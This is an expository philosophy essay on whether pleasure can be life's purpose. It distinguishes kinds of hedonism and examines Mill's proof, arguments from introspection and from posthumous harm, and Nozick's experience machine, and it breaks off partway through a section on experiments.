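# Can Pleasure Be the Purpose of Life? Hedonism, Its Rivals and the Value of a Longer Life

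## What is being asked when we ask for the purpose of life?

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasures make a life go well for the person living it, and only pains make it go badly. Pleasures and pains here include every experience that feels good or bad, from a hot bath to the satisfaction of finishing a proof, and from toothache to loneliness. Socrates and Protagoras put the view forward in one of Plato's dialogues, and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham built his moral theory on it in 1789. Hedonism also seems to offer an answer to a question that people ask outside philosophy, what life is for: it is for enjoying. The question has several meanings, and whether this is a good answer depends on which one a person has in mind.

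Analytic philosophers long distrusted the question of life's meaning. Some thought that only words and sentences can have a meaning, so the question misused language. According to *The Meaning of Life* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the favoured reading today is the "amalgam" approach, which treats the question as a placeholder for several others about purpose, significance, value, origins and destiny. A few philosophers still treat it as a single request for an account of the world that makes sense of everything else about human life. On either reading, we need to separate four of these questions before using hedonism to answer any of them.

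### Two lives, four questions

Colin and Vera are two invented people. Colin is healthy and easygoing, and has an undemanding job. He spends most evenings enjoying crossword puzzles, and dies at eighty having achieved nothing that anyone will remember. Vera is a virologist who discovers a vaccine that saves millions of children. She is lonely and depressed for most of her adult life, and takes little pleasure even in her successes. Which of them came closer to fulfilling the purpose of life?

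This could mean "Whose life was better for the person who lived it?" That is the question of *well-being*, or prudential value, which *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as what is ultimately good *for* a person. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, without being good for the donor. Vera's vaccine was good for the children, but theories of well-being disagree about whether discovering it was good for Vera. A hedonist will say that Colin had a much better life than Vera. Someone who thinks that achievement benefits people whether or not they enjoy it may prefer Vera's life, or at least hesitate.

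The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that "good for me" makes no sense. If I call pleasure good for me, he argued, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that Moore assumed what he needed to prove, namely that plain "good" is enough for every evaluative judgement we might want to make. The reply is persuasive, because without some notion of "good for" it is hard to say what people give up when they sacrifice themselves.

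The question might instead be whose life had more *meaning*. On the usual view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised 2026), meaning in life is good for its own sake, comes in degrees, and is conceptually distinct from both happiness and moral rightness. A person can gain meaning even if it leaves her worse off overall, and a scientific discovery can add meaning to her life without making her more virtuous. Vera is a strong candidate for a meaningful life, but Colin is a weak one, at least for the American philosopher Susan Wolf, whose *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007) uses endless crossword puzzles as an example of an activity that a person can love without its making her life meaningful. Wolf also requires that a person care about what she does, so Vera would fall short if she felt nothing for her work. We will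 therefore assume that she cares about it, however little pleasure it brings her.

What a person *morally ought* to aim at is a separate question. If Vera had tested early versions of the vaccine on patients without telling them, she would have done something seriously wrong, but many people would still call her life meaningful. Colin, who is kind to his neighbours and pays his debts, may have done everything morality requires of him. People also have reasons that come from neither morality nor self-interest. When Wolf visits her brother in hospital and spends a depressing hour in a cramped room, she goes out of love, not because she thinks the visit is good for her or because duty requires it. Wolf complains that earlier philosophers recognised only reasons of self-interest and duty, and so missed the ones that "give us a reason to go on".

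Finally, someone may be asking whether human life as a whole exists *for an end*. Swinburne (2016), in *The Meaning of Life*, distinguishes the question of what purpose anyone had in making humans from the question of what would give meaning to human lives. The first question is about the intentions of a maker, if there was one, and nothing about Colin or Vera helps answer it. An answer also wouldn't settle what anyone should live for. In one example from the literature, God made human beings as food for intergalactic travellers. Human life would then have a purpose, but no human being would have much reason to embrace it.

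A cosmic purpose could be hedonic. *C. S. Lewis on Pleasure and Happiness* interprets the Christian writer as holding that people were made for perfect happiness, that happiness consists entirely of pleasure, and that those who choose an ethical life will eventually receive it. On this view, Vera's misery would be temporary if she had lived ethically. But the purpose comes from the maker's intention, and hedonism supplies only its content. Hedonism alone does not explain why human beings exist. Most analytic philosophers now leave the cosmic question aside and ask about individual lives.

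### Final and instrumental value

All of this relies on the idea that something can be good for its own sake. *What Good is Meaning in Life?* (Woodard, 2017) defines *final value* as value that a thing could have independently of its causal consequences, and *instrumental value* as the value a thing has because it causes something with final value. Vera's grant applications had instrumental value because they paid for the laboratory, the laboratory because it produced the vaccine, and the vaccine because it kept children alive and well. The chain has to stop somewhere, at something worth having regardless of what it causes. Hedonists think that it always stops at pleasure or the absence of pain.

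The same thing can have both kinds of value, and one can be positive while the other is negative. The pain of a dog bite is bad in itself but may be useful if it teaches the victim to keep away from dogs.

Many writers say "intrinsic" where "final" appears here, and this usually does no harm. Strictly, though, a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends only on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues for keeping these ideas apart, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss the claim that some final values are not intrinsic. A letter from a dead friend might be an example, if its owner values it for its own sake, but because of who wrote it rather than its paper and ink. The question is whether pleasure is worth having as an end, so "final"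 is the right word.

Woodard aims to cast doubt on the usual view of meaning. Well-being and moral value can get worse without apparent limit, since there can always be more suffering or wickedness. Meaning, as people ordinarily think of it, stops at zero, because nothing is less meaningful than a meaningless life. This distinguishes meaning from well-being, but it also makes meaning look unlike any final value. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz avoids the difficulty by allowing for negative meaning, which a person would acquire by, say, blowing up the Sphinx for fun. But moral and aesthetic value seem enough to explain what is wrong with that. Likewise, perhaps Vera's life was "meaningful" only in that it did a lot of moral and scientific good. Woodard offers this as a challenge, not a refutation, but if it succeeds, hedonists have one fewer rival to explain away.

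### Three kinds of hedonism

At least three claims go by the name of hedonism, and only two of them are about value.

- *Psychological hedonism*: people only ever seek pleasure and the avoidance of pain.
- *Prudential hedonism*: only pleasure is finally good for a person, and only pain is finally bad for a person.
- *Axiological hedonism*: only pleasure is finally good at all, from any point of view, and only pain is finally bad.

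Without a qualifier, "hedonism" means the prudential claim in what follows.

If psychological hedonism is true, then Vera sought pleasure or relief all along and was bad at getting it. If prudential hedonism is true, her life was worse for her than Colin's was for him, whatever she wanted. But an axiological hedonist can still rank Vera's life far above Colin's in its effects, because the suffering she spared the children and their parents counts as much as anyone else's.

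Prudential hedonism does not entail axiological hedonism. The British philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, pain and virtue. In one, the virtuous people have the pleasure and the vicious people have the pain; in the other, it is the reverse. Ross thought the first world was better. If he was right, something besides pleasure and pain affects the value of a world, and axiological hedonism is false. A prudential hedonist can consistently agree with Ross, holding that the vicious people in the second world are doing well and that this is a large part of what is wrong with it.

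Psychological hedonism is the claim people most often use to support the others. Bentham combined it with an ethical claim in a single sentence, saying that pain and pleasure both "point out what we ought to do" and "determine what we shall do". *Hedonism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument from the psychological claim in three steps. Only pleasure and pain ultimately motivate us. All and only the things that ultimately motivate us have value or disvalue. Therefore only pleasure has value, and only pain has disvalue.

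Both premises face serious objections. Against the first, Bishop Joseph Butler observed in 1729 that people want esteem, love and knowledge. David Hume added hunger, thirst, the passions for fame, power and vengeance, and the wish that someone else should be happy. None of these is a desire for one's own pleasure. The psychological hedonist can answer that these desires are not basic. A basic desire is one that a person has regardless of what else they think its object will bring. On this account, Vera wants to find a vaccine only because she expects satisfaction from finding one. But being able to explain every desire this way is no evidence that the explanation is true. And if no conceivable behaviour could count against psychological hedonism, it is not a testable claim about human beings. Karl Popper made the same objection to psychoanalysis.

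The second premise is more important here because it would fail even if the first were true. What people pursue is not necessarily worth pursuing. If all human beings by nature ultimately wanted revenge, it would not follow that revenge was the only good. People also act on the pleasure they *expect*, whether or not it arrives, while a hedonist about value counts only pleasure that someone actually feels. And since the psychological claim usually concerns each person's *own* pleasure, it does not support the idea that everyone's pleasure is good from every point of view.

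Hedonism about value may be true even though the argument fails. Vera may have wanted the vaccine for its own sake, or for the children's, and it could still be true that only pleasure would have been good for her. Wolf notes that philosophers often make a parallel mistake about egoism, moving from the claim that people always seek their own good to the claim that they are rational only when they do.

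### What a hedonic purpose would need

*Grounding* the purpose of life in hedonic welfare, the balance of pleasure over pain, means showing that whatever makes a life worth pursuing comes down to that balance. Three things would have to be true.

Pleasure would have to be finally good. This is the easiest of the three to accept. Few philosophers have thought innocent pleasure worthless, although Aristotle thought some pleasures were base, and the German philosopher Franz Brentano held that pleasure in something bad is itself bad.

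If pleasure is the purpose of life, nothing else can be good as an end in itself. If knowledge or friendship is good for people apart from how it feels, then pleasure is one purpose among several and cannot ground the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism observes that considerations about how good pleasure feels could show at most that pleasure is sufficient for value, not that nothing else has value. How much "nothing else" must cover depends on the question. Prudential hedonism is enough if the purpose consists in one's own well-being, but a purpose that includes everything worth aiming at requires axiological hedonism.

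The goodness of pleasure would also have to give people something to live for. This does not follow from the other two conditions, since a thing can be good for someone without being something she could organise a life around. Vera is a hard case because her own pleasures are few and she does not work for their sake. She might live to relieve other people's suffering, which is a hedonic aim, but prudential hedonism alone does not give her a reason to adopt it. It identifies what is good for the children but does not explain why their good should concern her.

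Some philosophers would say that pleasure fails this last condition by definition. In *Meaning in Life* (2013), Metz holds that to ask about meaning just is to ask about something other than pleasant experience. His evidence is that we can speak of an unpleasant but meaningful life without contradiction. Stewart Goetz (2014) disagrees in a review of the book, suggesting that "meaningful" can mean "that which makes life worth living". On that reading, if pleasure alone makes life worth living, a meaningful life that contained only pain would be a contradiction. Helping others and making art would still matter, because they bring pleasure to others and to the person who does them.

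Goetz's reply leaves a hedonic answer possible, but it does so by using "meaning" to refer to what makes life worth living. Goetz accepts that people who ask about meaning also want to know whether things ultimately make sense. Neither definition can show whether pleasure is enough to live for.

### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an online poll, gives a rough picture of what professional philosophers believe, though it does not prove who is right. The organisers invited only philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and 1,785 of those invited (23%) completed it. The table, taken from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The rows do not add up to 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer or give another of their own.

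| Question | Accept or lean towards | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of life | subjective 33%, objective 32%, nonexistent 16% | 1,725 |
| Experience machine: would you enter? | yes 13%, no 77% | 1,642 |
| Immortality: would you choose it? | yes 45%, no 41% | 1,113 |
| Well-being | objective list 53%, desire satisfaction 19%, hedonism or experientialism 13% | 967 |

Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine would give a person, for life, any experiences she liked, without her knowing they were unreal. In the last row, an objective-list theorist holds that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and a desire theorist holds that what is good for people is getting what they want. The 13% option combines hedonism with "experientialism", a broader label that can also cover people who think experiences are valuable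 for reasons other than pleasantness, so even 13% may overstate support for hedonism.

The questions are also less precise than the distinctions above. A philosopher who answered that the meaning of life is nonexistent may have meant that the universe has no purpose, while still thinking Vera's life as meaningful as a life can be. The experience machine question is about what respondents would do, which may differ from what would be best for them. A convinced hedonist with young children might well stay out of the machine for their sake.

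## What does hedonism claim, and what is the case for it?

Bentham wanted to decide what to do by counting the pleasure and pain each option would cause. The factors in his "hedonic calculus" were how intense a feeling is, how long it lasts, how certain it is, how soon it will come, whether it will lead to more of the same or to its opposite, and how many people will have it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on hedonism, only intensity and duration have value in themselves for the person who has the feeling. The other factors matter because they affect how much more pleasure or pain that person or others can expect.

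### The hedonic sum

If only intensity and duration count, the value of a life for the person living it is a total. Write p(t) for the intensity of the person's pleasure at time t, q(t) for the intensity of the pain, and T for the length of the life. Lifetime well-being, W, is then

W = ∫₀ᵀ [p(t) − q(t)] dt

Where the intensities stay constant for a while, this means multiplying the net intensity by the time it lasts, and adding up the results.

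Suppose that Colin has five free hours and a toothache of intensity 2. If he ignores the tooth and does crosswords, which give him pleasure of intensity 3, he gains one unit an hour, for a total of 5. If he spends the first hour at the dentist, in pain of intensity 6, and the other four doing crosswords without the toothache, his total is −6 + 12 = 6, so going to the dentist is slightly better. With only four free hours, the totals would be 4 for ignoring the tooth and 3 for treating it, so he would do better to stay at home if he counted only today and not tomorrow's toothache. Certainty matters too. If the treatment had an even chance of failing, going to the dentist during the five hours would give him a total of either 6 or −2, an average of 2, and he would again do better to stay at home if he counted only today.

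These calculations need a single scale for all feelings, from toothache to the pleasure of a crossword. Doubling every number on it would change nothing important, but adding 1 to every number would favour longer lives regardless of what they contained. The scale therefore needs a real zero, where an experience is neither good nor bad. Some evidence suggests that people can use a common scale. Rawlette's *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* cites research by the physiologist Michel Cabanac and others, whose subjects rated physical and mental pleasures and displeasures on one scale and then tended to choose whatever gave the highest sum of ratings. This shows that people can trade very different experiences against each other. It is weaker evidence that the subjects were measuring amounts of feeling, since people who rated each option by how much they wanted it would have behaved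 in much the same way.

Anyone who uses the sum also values each moment on its own. An hour of pleasure counts the same whether it comes at the start or end of a life, and whether it follows misery or more pleasure. If we shuffled the hours of Colin's life without changing how any of them felt, W would stay the same.

Some hedonists deny that the value of a life is a simple sum of its pleasures and pains, so an objection to the sum is not necessarily an objection to hedonism. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that a pleasure that merely repeats earlier ones adds nothing in itself to the value of a life. He therefore defines hedonism without the sum, as the view that any two beings who felt exactly the same pleasures and pains during their lives must have been equally well or badly off in every respect. This definition also covers "dolorism", the view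 that pain is good for us and pleasure bad, so Bramble allows anyone worried by that to add that pleasure is the good one. Mill also departs from the simple sum, because he holds that some pleasures are higher in quality than others.

Some philosophers also disagree about which feelings to count. Gregory (2015), in *Hedonism*, points out that nausea, an itch you cannot scratch and the experience of eating a sand sandwich are bad for you without being painful, which is a reason to use "pain" in the broad sense. He also considers counting only feelings of happiness and unhappiness. The philosopher Daniel Haybron says that he gets pleasure from a cheeseburger but is "patently not happier" for it, and one might conclude that he is no better off either. On the simple sum he is better off, but only slightly.

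### What makes an experience pleasant?

Theories of pleasure disagree about what p(t) measures. On a *felt-quality theory*, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. Pallies defines this view in *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* as the claim that there is a set of felt qualities such that, necessarily, an experience is a pleasure if and only if it has one of them. On this view, if eating chocolate is a pleasure for you, any experience that feels just like it is also a pleasure, whoever has it. On an *attitude theory*, an experience is pleasant because the person having it likes it, wants it or favours it in some other way.

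Attitude theorists disagree about which attitude this is. The American philosopher Fred Feldman holds that a sensation is a pleasure if the person is pleased to be having it, and that being pleased is an attitude we cannot explain in terms of any other. Others appeal to desire. An early proposal was that a pleasure is an experience that its subject wants to continue, but someone walking past a garden may enjoy the scent of the flowers without wanting to linger. Requiring only that the person want the experience to be happening now would include too much, because someone can want a strange experience to be happening because it is interesting, without finding it pleasant. Chris Heathwood, another American philosopher, therefore holds that a sensation is a pleasure if, at the time, the person wants that very sensation to be occurring, for its own sake.

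Attitude theories are popular largely because of the *heterogeneity objection* to felt-quality theories. According to this objection, if pleasures are pleasures because of how they feel, they must all feel alike in some way, and they don't. Feldman compares the warm, dry, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, wet, invigorating pleasure of drinking a cold beer, and concludes that they have almost nothing in common as feelings. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had looked for a quality shared by all pleasures and found only that they were in some sense desirable.

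Bramble replies that people are poor observers of their own experience. He borrows a story from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. Schwitzgebel sincerely looks for anger and finds none, but she is right. In an example of Haybron's, people live with a whining refrigerator for so long that they stop noticing it. When the noise stops, they realise that they have a headache and that the whining had been spoiling their experience. If we can miss feelings as large as these, we could also miss one that sunbathing and beer have in common. In *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, Bramble suggests that every pleasant experience might have many tiny feelings of pleasure scattered through it, each almost imperceptible by itself.

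This weakens the objection but gives us no reason to believe in the common feeling. If careful observers cannot find it, introspection cannot confirm it. Other defences of felt-quality theories do not require people to be such bad observers. The philosopher Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness with the volume of sounds. A trumpet and a pneumatic drill can be equally loud and sound nothing like each other, yet nobody concludes that we don't hear loudness. The philosopher Eden Lin made a related reply in 2020, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his view, the warmth of the sun on one's skin is only part of a pleasure. The other part is pleasantness, which could feel exactly the same in the case of the beer.

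Attitude theories seem to imply that headaches hurt because people hate them, whereas most people would say that they hate headaches because headaches hurt. Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, add another objection. They imagine Bob, who has painful haemorrhoids, loses his job, gets caught in freezing rain and breaks a toe, and then his girlfriend leaves him. Twin Bob's day feels exactly the same, including the self-belittling thoughts. If the attitude that makes experiences pleasant has no feeling of its own, Twin Bob could have that attitude towards everything that happens to him, and his day would then be extremely pleasant. Pallies and Dietz cannot make sense of this. Attitude theorists could avoid the problem by saying that wanting or liking an experience always has a characteristic feel. But then all pleasures would have a feeling in common, and the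 heterogeneity objection would count against attitude theories as well.

We can also easily imagine a creature that is wholly indifferent to whatever felt quality we pick, and it would be odd to insist that the creature benefits from having it. This applies the resonance constraint, which holds that what is good for people must somehow appeal to them. In a similar real case, some patients who take morphine still feel the sensation of their injury but no longer mind it. An attitude theorist will say that their attitude has changed, while Rawlette thinks they have lost a feeling of badness that normally comes with the sensation. She cites Paul Brand, who tried to protect people with leprosy who could not feel pain in their hands and feet by giving them gloves and socks with pressure sensors. They ignored the warnings. Brand then made the warnings hurt, by causing pain in a part of the body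 that still had sensation, and the patients switched the system off. Rawlette concludes that the mind needs a signal that people both feel and are motivated by.

That fits a felt-quality theory, but it fits at least as well with the view that feeling and wanting are both essential to pleasure and pain. Pallies defends a hybrid theory, on which pleasant experiences are those that dispose us to want them because of how they feel. The hybrid approach seems the most promising of the three because it explains why pleasures matter to the people who have them without requiring pleasures to feel alike.

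The choice affects how close hedonism is to desire theory. If Heathwood is right about pleasure, a pleasant life is one full of satisfied desires about one's own sensations, so Bramble counts Heathwood as both a hedonist and a desire theorist. If pleasure is a felt quality, the two theories are much further apart, because an experience could be good for a person who did not want it.

### Mill's argument from desire

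Hedonism fits many ordinary judgements. Gregory observes that torture, depression and headaches are bad for us, and that the natural explanation is that they feel bad. Hedonism also fits the judgement that cars and numbers, which have no experiences, have no well-being. But someone who thinks that friendship and knowledge are also good for us can agree that headaches are bad because they feel bad. Hedonists need a reason to believe that *nothing but* pleasure is good for people. The most famous attempt to give one is the "proof" in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, by Bentham's follower John Stuart Mill. Its core is as follows.

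1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.
2. Each person desires his or her own happiness, which for Mill means pleasure and the absence of pain.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
4. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and whatever has become part of their happiness.
5. So happiness is the only thing that is good as an end.

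Mill also argued that if each person's happiness is a good to that person, then everyone's happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Critics have called this a fallacy of composition, like inferring that a crowd has a mother because each person in it has one. Utilitarians have to address this objection, but prudential hedonists don't need Mill's inference.

Sayre-McCord (2009), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, begins a defence of Mill by asking how many serious mistakes a brilliant philosopher can make in a single paragraph. In that paragraph, Mill argues that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. The standard complaint is that he equivocates. "Visible" means *able* to be seen, but his conclusion requires "desirable" to mean *worth* desiring. Millions of people want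 cigarettes, which proves that it is possible to want them but not that they are worth wanting. *J. S. Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility* (1957) notes that critics have very often accused Mill of the "naturalistic fallacy" here, roughly the mistake of inferring what is good from what people desire.

A more charitable reading starts from Mill's claim that desire is the "sole evidence" of desirability, which Liberty Fund's *Mill's Utilitarianism* discusses in a section of its introduction. Evidence can be good without being conclusive. Our eyesight is fallible, but we have no better way to find out what is in front of us, and perhaps our desires are similar evidence of what is good. It would be hard to convince anyone that something was good if nobody had ever wanted it, even after trying it. On this reading, the step from desire to value looks reasonable, and Mill does not need "desirable"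 to mean "able to be desired".

But if desire is evidence of value, then people's desires for knowledge, esteem and virtue are evidence that these are good too, which makes it harder to conclude that *only* happiness is good. Mill saw this problem, and answered that some people do want virtue as an end, but that for them it has become "part" of happiness. Taken literally, this means that happiness includes being virtuous as well as feeling pleasure, which is no longer hedonism. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) suggests a less literal reading, in which Mill denies that anyone wants virtue for its own sake. On this reading, some people seem to want it that way because they connect virtue with pleasure much more closely than people who behave well only so that others will treat them well. This makes Mill consistent, but his argument then depends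 on psychological hedonism, and so is open to Butler's and Hume's objections to it. The proof offers some evidence that happiness is good, but little evidence that nothing else is.

### The argument from introspection

If hedonists could tell that pleasure is good simply by feeling it, they would not need to rely on what people want. Sinhababu's *The epistemic argument for hedonism* begins with scepticism about all our moral beliefs. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu takes such examples to show that people disagree very deeply about morality, and argues as follows.

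1. In any moral disagreement, at least one party is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, so there is a great deal of moral error.
3. Where there is a great deal of error, we should keep only the beliefs that we formed in a reliable way.
4. Introspection, attending to what an experience is like, is reliable, and it tells us that pleasure is good.
5. We have no other reliable way of arriving at basic moral beliefs.
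6. So we should believe that pleasure is good, together with whatever follows from that, and suspend our other moral beliefs.

Sinhababu says that when we look at a lemon, we can notice that the experience of yellow is bright, and that we can notice in the same way that an experience of pleasure is good. He also uses this analogy to answer the heterogeneity objection, since seeing a lemon and seeing a sunny sky are very different experiences that are both bright. In a shorter version of the case in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he measures the reliability of a process by the probability that the beliefs it generates are true.

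Rawlette goes further and holds that pleasure is good by definition. She asks us to imagine a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. Colours, sounds and smells are straightforward, but the scientist can describe two other qualities only as "good" and "bad". She thinks our concepts of intrinsic goodness and badness come from these two qualities, and that if we had never felt them, we would have no idea what it was for something to be good in itself.

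Both arguments need introspection to be trustworthy, but Bramble defended felt-quality theories by arguing that it is not. This conflict is less serious than it looks, because Schwitzgebel, on whom Bramble relies, accepts that we can tell whether we are in serious pain. Noticing that agony is awful is also much easier than working out what the pleasures of sunbathing and drinking beer have in common. Still, a hedonist cannot say that introspection is too crude for us to learn whether all pleasures feel alike, and then rely on it to establish that they all have the same quality of goodness.

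A harder problem is how to get from "this feels good" to "this *is* good". Joe Carlsmith, a critic of what he calls "meta-ethical hedonism", argues that if value is something over and above pleasure, knowing directly what pleasure feels like does not give us access to value. Hedonists can reply that value is not a separate property. Sinhababu suggests that goodness might turn out to be pleasure in the way that water turned out to be H₂O, while Rawlette says that "pleasant" and "intrinsically good" mean the same thing.

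Rawlette's claim faces Moore's *open question argument*. "Is pleasure good?" seems like a real question, but "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not, so "good" and "pleasant" cannot have the same meaning. Rawlette answers that "good" has several senses, and that the question seems open because a pleasure can be bad overall through its effects, as when a torturer enjoys his work. She thinks nobody could sensibly say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. She is right that this sounds absurd, but a claim can be absurd without contradicting a definition. "Gratuitous cruelty is admirable in every way" sounds equally absurd, and we don't conclude that "admirable" means "free from gratuitous cruelty".

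Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, it cannot show that nothing else is. By attending to the pleasure of seeing a friend, I may learn that the pleasure is good, but I will learn nothing about the value of the friendship, which is not an experience. Sinhababu accepts this, so he concludes only that we should doubt that other things are good, not that we should deny it. The doubt depends entirely on the claim that we have no other reliable way of forming basic moral beliefs. Anyone who is confident that cruelty is wrong, apart from the suffering it causes, has some reason to reject that claim. Rawlette's definition would rule out other intrinsic goods, but only by implying that people who believe in them misunderstand a word. Ross, who thought a world better if the virtuous had the pleasure, may have been mistaken, but he does not seem to have misunderstood the word.

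The argument also concerns goodness in general, rather than what is good *for* someone. Sinhababu thinks it supports universal hedonism, since if my pleasure is good because of how it feels, so is anyone else's that feels the same. This might give Vera a reason to care about the children. But someone who accepted the argument could still ask whether Vera's own discoveries benefited her.

### The argument from the absence of posthumous benefits

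Bramble finds most arguments for hedonism unconvincing, but he thinks one is compelling. It is directly about well-being and relies on the *experience requirement*, the claim that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects how that person's experience feels. Gregory illustrates the requirement's appeal by imagining that your brother has moved to Australia and cannot be contacted. In one day he enjoys a party, breaks his arm, gets treatment that numbs the pain, learns that he is dying of cancer, and then learns that the doctors can cure him. If his fortunes affect your well-being even when you know nothing about them, your own life has been getting better and worse all day without your noticing, which many people find incredible.

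Others do not, and Bramble offers them an argument.

1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so even after her death.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm a person after her death.
3. So nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences.
4. If that is so, it is probably because benefiting and harming people just consists in affecting their experiences.
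5. If benefiting and harming people just consists in affecting their experiences, it probably consists in affecting their pleasures and pains.
6. So hedonism is probably true.

Bramble argues that nothing benefits the dead, citing Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and other artists whose lives were full of loneliness, illness and despair at the neglect of their work, and who became enormously successful after they died. If that success had benefited them, Bramble argues, their lives would not have been so unfortunate after all, yet we still think of their lives as tragic. The experience requirement would explain why. If something has to affect a person's experiences to benefit them, nothing can benefit them after death, because death permanently ends their experiences.

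The last steps are weaker than they look, because Bramble assumes that if only experiences matter, then only pleasures and pains do. Someone could accept the experience requirement and still think that an experience of awe, or of understanding something difficult, is good for a person in addition to its pleasantness. Bramble has a good reply, though, to people who try to combine the requirement with other goods by saying, for instance, that fame benefits a person only when it comes with pleasure. Someone could lose her fame without finding out, and keep the pleasure. On their view she would be worse off even though her experience had not changed, which the requirement rules out.

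For the same reason, hedonists who accept an attitude theory of pleasure, such as Feldman and Heathwood, cannot use Bramble's argument and would need a different one. If wanting a sensation is what makes it pleasant, a person could turn a neutral sensation into a pleasure by starting to want it. Her well-being would then change even though her experience felt the same. Bramble concludes that hedonists should be felt-quality theorists.

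Another possible interpretation is that van Gogh's fame benefited him, but by much less than his suffering harmed him, so his life was still unfortunate on the whole. Bramble mentions this possibility and asks for a principled reason why posthumous benefits should always be small. A desire theorist can offer one. Van Gogh wanted people to appreciate his paintings, but he presumably also wanted, every day for years, not to be lonely or ill. Satisfying one desire, even a strong one, need not make up for frustrating all those others.

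Other philosophers agree that nothing can benefit or harm the dead, but explain this without the experience requirement. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, discusses the "problem of the missing subject", which goes back to Epicurus. Harm requires somebody to be harmed, and after death there is nobody. This explanation still allows living people to be harmed by things they never notice. Bramble asks why a person's existence should matter if her noticing anything does not. Someone who thinks that friendship and knowledge are good for people can easily reply that only a person who exists can have a friend or know something.

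Others accept posthumous harm. In Heathwood's example, Zed wants to be cremated, but after his death his relatives bury him instead. On a standard desire theory this is bad for Zed, because he did not get what he wanted. The most common answer to the problem of the missing subject is that the harm falls on Zed while he is still alive, because he has a desire that will be frustrated. This does not mean that the burial changes how he feels or causes anything in the past, though it is strange to think that a burial next week could make someone's life worse today. Heathwood's impression is that most people reject posthumous harm when asked. They are readier to agree that we can *wrong* the dead, for instance by breaking a promise to them, but that could be because it violates their rights without harming them.

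According to Heathwood, the most important argument for posthumous harm begins with unfelt harm to the living. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and whose acquaintances despise him and ridicule him behind his back while treating him politely to his face. He never finds out and never suffers as a result. If this is still a misfortune for him, then the experience requirement is false. Harm would not have to affect anyone's experience, so perhaps it could also happen after death.

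This argument and Bramble's share the premise that if unfelt harm is possible, so is posthumous harm. Bramble is sure that nothing can harm the dead, so he concludes that the betrayed man is no worse off. His opponents are sure that the man is worse off, so they conclude that the dead can be harmed too. Both arguments are valid, so logic alone doesn't settle which to accept. The judgement about the betrayed man seems at least as secure as the one about van Gogh, because the man is alive during the betrayal and we need no theory about the dead to think it a misfortune for him.

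## Does the experience machine refute hedonism?

Nagel's betrayed man is worse off only if something he never notices can be bad for him. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar question about a whole life. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, and asked whether you should plug in for life. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain through electrodes so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. Once inside, you would not know you were there.

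Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in, as most philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey did. For decades, textbooks treated the case as a decisive refutation of hedonism. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014) lists 28 authors who stated or implied that the case refutes hedonism, or any theory on which only mental states matter to well-being.

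### What hedonists have to deny

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. Plugging in would not be best for the person who did it.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for that person.
3. So hedonism is false.

The argument has no premise about whether people *would* plug in. Suppose Vera is offered a place in the machine, where she would seem to have friends and to discover her vaccine, and would enjoy almost every day. Outside, she would be lonely and depressed, but the vaccine would be real. Vera refuses because the children will die without it. A hedonist can accept that she refuses, and even that she is right to, while insisting that she has given up a much better life for herself. Most hedonists deny the first premise. Only psychological hedonists need to explain why she refuses.

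As Bramble reads Nozick, imagining what we would choose helps us see that the first premise is true, and Nozick gives no further argument for it. In his later book *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick thought that we want contact with reality because it matters, and denied that our wanting it is what makes it matter.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes another way to support the premise. Many people care about living in contact with reality, and perhaps the best explanation is that such contact is good for them. This argument fails if something else better explains why people refuse to enter the machine.

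### The experiments

One possible explanation for refusing to plug into Nozick's machine is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, since anyone who plugs in gives up the only life they know. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the case by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along, connected by mistake in place of someone else. They could stay and forget having been told this, or go back to their real lives. Each group of about 24 students read a different description of those real lives.

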